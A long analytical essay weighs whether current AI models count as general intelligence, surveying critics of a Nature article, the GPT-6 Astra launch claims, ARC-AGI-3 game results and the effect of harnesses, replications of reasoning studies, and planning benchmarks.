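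Their answer about agency has drawn the most resistance. They accept that present models do not form independent goals, but compare them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent even though it never initiates anything. Will Conner objects at Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that they assume the opposite without argument when they make the oracle comparison.

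This objection conflates choosing one's own goals with working out the intermediate steps towards a goal someone else has set. Commenters at Leiter Reports note that reasoning models already set subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end, and that companies have good reasons not to sell systems with unpredictable goals of their own. For example, an employer who wants the accounts finished by Friday needs a system that can work out the steps, and would probably be alarmed if it chose its own goals.

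Chen and colleagues are less convincing about learning. They respond to the objection that models need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, whose rules stay the same, but a slow learner may never catch up in a job that changes every few months.

### Criticisms that affect what a system can be relied on to do

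We can judge whether a criticism matters in practice by asking whether we would expect the system to behave differently if the criticism were correct. Several of the criticisms do matter by this test.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues at Daily Nous that what an answer is evidence of depends partly on how it was produced. A quick look is usually enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if many people were making convincing fakes. In the same way, an exam result is good evidence of a person's ability because we know how people pass exams.

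Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidates have a certain ability and 95% of those who have it pass a test. If only 1% of the others pass, a candidate who passes has a 99% chance of having the ability. If half of the others pass because they have practised on thousands of similar questions, the chance falls to 66%. The same score is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person if training can produce the score without the ability. The best response is to test with problems that differ from anything in the training data, which are harder to solve by practice alone. Someone who relies on such problems can infer ability from the score without treating the model as if it were a person.

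The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Developers train language models to produce text that people take as a sign of thought, so he considers it circular to treat that text as proof of thought. But he accepts that the problem hardly arises for programming, because code either runs or doesn't. It is more serious for work without an independent check, such as consoling a lonely person, where fluent language can hide that the system isn't helping.

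*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, is the longer version of a reply they published in Nature. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from those without, even in pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

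Their more recent example compares how humans and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. Comparing only the final ratings on clear cases would not have revealed this difference.

Chen and colleagues can reply that intelligence doesn't have to work as it does in humans. This answers the pigeon example in principle, but it doesn't help the editor. A better reply is that the difference in the news study was a difference in behaviour, and the researchers found it by testing difficult cases. Differences in process matter to users when they lead to different results somewhere, and researchers can look for those results through careful testing.

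Chen and colleagues say that "hallucinations", the false statements that models make with confidence, are becoming less common, and that humans also have false memories. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the new model's rate on an internal hallucination benchmark was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the previous model. But Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions are outside her expertise. A lower error rate doesn't fully answer these objections, because errors are much easier to manage when they fall in the parts that the writer flagged as uncertain.

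The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives a more specific example at Leiter Reports. Studies by law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter argues that judges sometimes rely on policy or political views that they leave out of their written opinions, so the real reasons are missing from the opinions used to train a model. One commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence, and another suggested that developers could train a model to take such reasons into account. Both may be right, but a law firm would still want to compare a model's predictions with actual rulings before relying on it.

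### Criticisms that concern only the word "intelligence"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also accuse people who announce AGI of weakening its definition. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that some researchers now apply it to strong benchmark results. But Gubrud, Goertzel, and Legg and Hutter did not share a single original standard, and Legg and Hutter's formula, which the critics cite, sets no threshold that anyone could have lowered.

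Even if they were right about the history, we would learn nothing new about what a model can do. The robustness they ask for is worth measuring, whether or not it belongs in the definition. They wrote before the mathematical advances of later 2026, so their view that models mainly recombine existing techniques needs checking against newer results.

In *AI and the human mind*, another letter in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating humans and language models as "black boxes" that we can judge only by their outputs. We do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but we know that engineers built language models by statistically optimising them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without invoking intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism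 can't fully explain.

Engineers can know what they trained a network to do without knowing how it does it. Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers have begun to find some of the mechanisms. Commenters at Leiter Reports cite work on circuits that detect a new pattern in a text and continue it, and on signs that models plan part of an answer before writing it.

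Vannacci's standard is also too strict for any machine to meet, because a machine's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, even when nobody has worked out the details. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of brain cells, we would hardly conclude that people had never been intelligent. Mechanism and intelligence can both explain the same behaviour, just as a chess program can follow its code and also defend its king.

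The philosopher Edward Feser makes the most thorough conceptual criticism in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report. He considers the definition circular because it explains intelligence through "cognitive" tasks, and "cognitive" usually means requiring intelligence. He also finds it too broad. A miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could "prove" that pyrite was gold, and Feser thinks a definition based on performance similarly fails to separate real intelligence from imitation. For him, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another. He argues that computers only manipulate symbols without grasping their meaning, and compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks never become real magic however convincing they are.

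The first reader to comment on Feser's article accused him of begging the question too, since he gives no way to tell real intelligence from a very good imitation. The comparison with magic also fails for many tasks, because a machine that writes a valid proof has produced a real proof, while a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half. Feser could answer that the machine doesn't understand the proof. But he also says that fixing a model's errors only makes the simulation more convincing, so no improvement in performance could change his mind. His conclusion might matter for whether a machine can understand a promise or hold a belief, but it gives engineers no reason to change their predictions of how a model will perform.

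Maudlin makes a similar point with an imaginary look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table could pass the Turing test, but nobody would call it intelligent. It would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries to cover every sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies, correctly, that size is irrelevant to his point, which is that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But no real system can store every reply, so a model that handles such a range of conversations must exploit regularities in them. Its reliability depends on how well those regularities hold in new cases.

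*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This seems the most sensible answer to the question of whether the term applies. It also means that anyone who needs to predict a system's behaviour has to ask about its particular abilities.

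### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried reports that he was more tentative about whether Astra itself was the model that reached it: "I think it might be about this model." According to Siegler, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported less cautiously that he had said Astra qualified as AGI.

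Information Age reports that Brockman supported his claim by stressing Astra's ability to operate a computer, for instance by filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets. This does extend what a language model can do beyond answering questions. But in the results that OpenAI published, Astra scores 72.6% on a test of computer use and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2%, and such a small difference is weak evidence that a new era has started. On a general index of model ability in the same announcement, Astra scores 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. If overall benchmark performance were the criterion, Claude Fable 5.1 would have the stronger claim to be AGI. Astra's lead was much larger on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which runs that test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

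Nvidia's Jensen Huang was less cautious. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that he was responding to Astra. It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and in August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks. Intelligence that is general only for certain tasks is hard to distinguish from narrow intelligence. Huang also sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, which doesn't make him wrong, but he offered little argument that could be judged separately from his authority.

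Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard is stricter than the one in Nature, which requires only "almost all" tasks and allows odd gaps. Unlike most claims in this debate, his prediction is easy to check, and any failures people find could be useful to someone whose work includes those tasks.

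Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions instead. She told Information Age that "economically valuable work" depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward. Another of the company's phrases, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, at which tasks or with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support that judgement. But this is a reason to call the question undecided, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

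OpenAI's charter definition of AGI refers to paid work, which at least suggests what evidence to look for. The company's GDPval benchmark measures performance on economically valuable tasks, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials gave no GDPval score for Astra.

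## Can current models solve problems unlike those in their training data?

Researchers have tested whether language models only recombine what they have read, as sceptics claim, by giving them games nobody had seen before and altered versions of familiar puzzles. In 2026, models also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

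*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) traces ARC Prize's focus on learning efficiency to a definition of AGI that co-founder François Chollet proposed in 2019. Suppose two clerks are equally skilled at using a booking system, but one learned it in an afternoon and the other needed a month. If both started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first clerk more intelligent.

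His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires more than the basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting that children have by about the age of four.

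Language models did badly on these puzzles until late 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but needed longer chains of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The winning entry in ARC Prize's competition scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Some of this progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check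 the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until it covered most of the rules a puzzle designer might think of. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much such training had raised the scores.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. The games wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

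Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided similarities to existing games. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private.

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Roughly ten people attempted each game, without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean that a typical person solves them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another.

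The score depends on how many actions a system needs as well as on whether it succeeds:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions an AI takes to complete a level with the median for first-time human players who completed it. If the median is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The score for a level is capped at 115%, which limits the effect of a lucky shortcut. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that matches the median on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

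A score of 25% could come from a system that finished every level with twice as many actions as a person, or from one that played a few levels well and got stuck on the rest. A score of 100% is a higher standard than "average human" because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

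### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their recorded games to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out how to use it to win. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its piece. The second level required it to match and push shapes, and it never recovered from its mistake.

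The models also kept mistaking the new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and then wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. They fell back on the nearest match in their training data, which is very close to what the sceptics would predict.

The scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory-management features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra wrote notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

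ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person to explore them.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what Astra could remember between moves. With the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes. With the provider's harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

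In July, OpenAI had discovered how much this matters when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text.

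Chollet accepted part of this criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

There is good reason for that rule, because a harness can contain a strategy that its human designers worked out, and that strategy may be useless in a different game. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it.

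The provider's harness for Astra contains no such strategy and seems to be the better test of whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it.

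The harness can't explain all of the progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. When both use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released about two months apart.

It is less clear how Astra improved so quickly. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize warned about this in its technical report, and anyone could study the public games from March onwards. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, the score would show that it can learn a new game of a familiar type. That would still be an achievement, because each game has its own rules, but we would learn less about how Astra would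 handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

### Smaller and open models

By late November, several models had nearly perfect scores, while many others could hardly play. The table shows a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
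| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equally good at the grid puzzles, but one scores 72% on the games and the other less than 3%. No one could have predicted this gap from the puzzle scores alone. The puzzles and the games are supposed to test the same ability, so the gap suggests either that the games also require other skills, such as exploring and remembering, or that some of the puzzle scores came from practice.

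The highest scores in the table come from runs with the providers' harnesses. Faisal gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness, which reverses their ranking. The list doesn't show which harness each weaker model used, and a better one might raise some of their scores a great deal.

Results from the open competition support that suspicion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tried a few moves at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files it could consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, although one of the selected entries used extra training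 on recordings of the system at work.

ARC Prize would not count such a result as evidence about AGI, because people designed the system for this benchmark. But the human contribution can be fairly small. Tufa Labs, which led the competition in June, let its model write and run its own code, and ARC Prize reports that adding hand-made tools worsened the results.

A buyer can't assume that one current model's results apply to another. A company that reads about Astra's 99.9% result and then installs a cheaper model may get a system that can't learn an unfamiliar interface at all, at least without a much better harness.

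### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize published its data on human players with the comment "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A few months later, a comparison with the same data showed that Astra played more efficiently than the median successful player. ARC Prize described this as a major milestone but still declined to call Astra AGI.

Its main reason is that the games are limited and orderly. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite way to win. Real work often has none of these features. ARC Prize had also said from the start, before seeing Astra's results, that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

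Chollet gave a more general criterion in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, a sequence of benchmarks is more informative than any single one, because each time AI masters a test, researchers look for another on which people still do better. If they kept failing to find one, the claim that AGI had arrived would be much stronger.

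The next test, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit this criterion well. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027 and wants it to measure an "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Most people rarely invent anything important. A test that both Astra and an average adult fail could be useful to a research laboratory, but it would not show that Astra falls short of human generality. To test for that, ARC Prize will need inventive tasks that ordinary people can do.

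### The cost of learning

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by the number of actions in the game. It doesn't count the model's training data or its computation between moves, and Joscha Bach criticises models for using too much of both. He objects that they need the entire internet, and he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not use vast computing power for even the simplest query. Such a system, he said, would be more compact than a human mind, yet learn and reason much better.

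The figures for Astra support Bach's point about computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Most of that was payment for their time. The energy their brains used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

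Evidence also suggests that solving some of these problems doesn't require training on a huge amount of text. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable weights and no earlier training. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, learns from that puzzle alone and takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But CompressARC can't draft a letter or explain a tax form. Language models get those abilities from the large amount of training text that Bach considers excessive.

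Bach's objection is a strong argument against calling Astra intelligent in Chollet's original sense, which takes prior knowledge and experience into account. The objection matters less to a company that only wants to automate a task, unless the company's field barely appears in the training data, in which case the model's enormous preparation may not help.

### School problems with new names and numbers

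ARC-AGI uses unfamiliar material. Another approach is to change a familiar problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. The best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, starts from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems whose answers may be in models' training data. It turns 100 of the problems into templates and generates 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A child who can work out how many apples Sophie has left should also be able to work out how many pears Omar has left.

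Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning and were imitating solutions from their training data. In a separate test, they added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as one saying that some of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%.

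In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models and analysed the results more carefully. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. There are also only 100 original questions, which makes the comparison uncertain. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, its score will typically vary by about four points either way by luck. Once Długosz and colleagues took the templates into account, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

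Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder even for someone who understands the problem. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. The larger numbers also weaken the argument based on so many models getting worse together. All the models answered the same questions, so we would expect a general decline if those questions were slightly harder.

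The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2 made mistakes when it had to do the arithmetic itself, but not when it could write a short program for a computer to run. Gemma-2b did better when it first listed the known quantities and the goal. Llama 3 often gave no answer when the required format changed. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns, and that is an inference from their answers, because nobody inspected their internal workings.

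This is a serious criticism of the original conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the models could reason. An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real but too small for the experiment to detect. If performance hadn't really changed for any of the 20 models, we would expect about one significant result by chance at the usual threshold, not eight. Długosz and colleagues left out the test with irrelevant sentences, which had produced the largest drops. All their models were small and openly available, and none is close to today's best. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Astra in either direction.

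### Longer and longer puzzles

Apple researchers led by Parshin Shojaee, including Mirzadeh, tried a different approach in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles whose solutions can be made longer without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

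On easy puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than ordinary models, and sometimes did worse. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds of model failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that level, they began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned general problem-solving methods.

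In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the test had caused many of the failures. The models had to write out every move, and could produce at most about 64,000 tokens. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, so it would not fit even if each move took only two tokens. The river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scoring still counted the models' answers as failures. In a small trial, Lawsen found that models could write a program to print the moves for 15 discs.

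Both criticisms are correct, but they don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. The models were already failing at around ten discs, where the solution would easily have fitted. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could solve a Tower of Hanoi that needed 31 moves but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested this was because the Tower of Hanoi is much more common on the internet. That explanation remains plausible for those models, and it supports the sceptics.

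The programs that Lawsen obtained don't settle the question either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have copied the solution. A stronger test would be to have a model write a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle. Astra did something close to this when ARC Prize let it run code during the games. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, then added a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what it saw. No textbook contains the solution to that game, although the search methods Astra used are well known.

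Forbidding such programs also changes what the puzzles measure, because writing out a thousand moves mostly tests whether a model can follow a long procedure without mistakes. A person would probably make a mistake too, and we would not conclude that she had misunderstood the puzzle.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open mathematical problem has no known solution for a model to copy. Bigio and Sanders mention that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which no single line is the only connection between two parts. It states that we can always choose a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. A cube is an easy example, since the outlines of its six faces use each edge twice. The difficulty is to prove it for every such network, including those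 whose lines must cross when drawn on a flat surface.

Another result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Faisal credits it to the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. This may not show what Claude could do alone, because a human expert can suggest an approach, spot a dead end or recognise a promising idea. But it does show that a model can contribute to mathematics at the highest level.

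These results refute the simplest sceptical view, that models can only repeat answers they have seen. In one sense, a model could have found the proofs by recombining known techniques, but so could a person, since nearly all proofs build on earlier ones. If, for illustration, a proof takes ten steps and there are 1,000 known techniques to choose from at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion every second would need more than two thousand times the age of the universe to try them all. Finding the right sequence therefore requires being very good at telling which steps are promising, which is a large part of what we normally mean by mathematical reasoning.

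The claim that models are "only recombining" therefore has to be made more precise before it can predict anything. The most useful version is in ARC Prize's own technical report, which states that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers the necessary knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so even impressive proofs are compatible with this version. It predicts much weaker results in fields where written knowledge is scarce or answers are hard to check.

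ARC Prize exaggerates when it claims that people's reasoning, unlike that of models, is not tied to what they know about a field. Someone who has never studied company law can't reason well about a merger, however clever she is. But a person may still need far fewer examples than a model before she can reason about a new field, and researchers can measure that difference.

Another version holds that models can use existing ideas but can't create new ones. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as firmly science fiction. After the mathematical results of that autumn, this confidence looks misplaced, at least for mathematics. It will take time to answer the separate question of whether the new proofs introduce concepts that other mathematicians will use elsewhere. The fame of a problem is a poor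 guide to this, because a proof can settle a famous problem by cleverly combining old methods, and the proof of a less famous problem can open up a new field.

### What success at games and proofs has in common

Success on one kind of unfamiliar problem is not enough to predict success on another. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a conjecture that had been open for about fifty years. Yet even with its better memory settings, it scored 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Its mathematical ability would have been a poor guide to how quickly it could learn a simple game, although Astra later did much better at the games.

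The evidence strongly suggests that the best current models can reason about some problems they have not seen before. They can form a theory of an unfamiliar game and use it to win, and they can find proofs that nobody had written down. The older experiments found real weaknesses in the models of 2024 and 2025, but the experiments' designs exaggerated some of those weaknesses, and the results can't show whether newer models still have them.

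The games, puzzles and proofs all have fixed rules and a definite test of success, and someone else decided which problems were worth solving. A manager who asks why customers are leaving has no such test, and may find halfway through that it was the wrong question. ARC-AGI-3 also does not test whether a system that has mastered a game can still play it a month later, whereas an employer would expect the clerk who learned the booking system in an afternoon to remember it.

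## Can current models plan?

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal within given constraints. Early tests suggested that language models could barely plan how to rearrange five toy blocks. By 2026 the best models could compete with specialised planning programs on formal puzzles, but they still wrote many holiday itineraries that would have gone wrong.

### A problem with three blocks

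Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. We may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. We can do this in three moves by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

The best first move is to put C on the table, which achieves neither half of the goal and is useful only for the moves it makes possible later. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal at once, but both blocks are then on top of A, so we have to take the tower apart again, and the whole job takes five moves.

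Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies each action's preconditions (the facts that must be true before the action) and its effects, so a computer can check a plan mechanically. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) goes through the plan one action at a time, confirming that each action's preconditions hold at that point, and then confirms that the plan has reached the goal. Checking a plan of 16 moves takes 16 such steps, but finding one can be much harder. If four moves are possible at every point, there are more than four billion sequences of that length.

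### The case for a separate checker

Between 2022 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could propose plans but could not guarantee that the plans would work. A classical planning program searches through possible actions and tracks their effects, so any plan it returns will work in the world as described. A language model produces a likely continuation of a text, and nothing in that process ensures that each action's preconditions are met. It can write a plan that resembles many successful ones but includes an impossible step, such as lifting a block from the bottom of a tower.

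The group's benchmark, PlanBench, tested models on block-stacking and similar problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that the benchmark's block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet early models could not solve them reliably. A version called Mystery Blocksworld renames the actions but keeps the logic. Renaming makes no difference to a planning program, which uses only the formal rules, but some early language models could not solve a single renamed problem.

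These failures were good evidence that the models relied on familiar words, but weaker evidence that they could not plan at all, because people also find a puzzle harder when its pieces have nonsense names.

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed "LLM-Modulo", which pairs the model with an external checker. The model suggests a plan, the checker reports any errors, and the model tries again. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of the idea on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10–12% of the puzzles alone and about 43% with external planning software.

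A checker can reject invalid plans, but it can't ensure that the model ever finds a valid one. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance that at least one works, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts don't help.

### Language models against planning programs

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with some of the best planning programs on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, scheduling lifts and delivering packages. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers first published the comparison in November 2025 and added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, in a revision.

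| Solver | Problems solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any single planning program, and the results suggest that it wasn't mainly recalling solutions. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names, but only in four of the eight kinds of problem. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems among those four kinds and seven fewer among the other four. If it had relied mainly on recall, we would expect a much larger drop among the kinds it didn't recognise.

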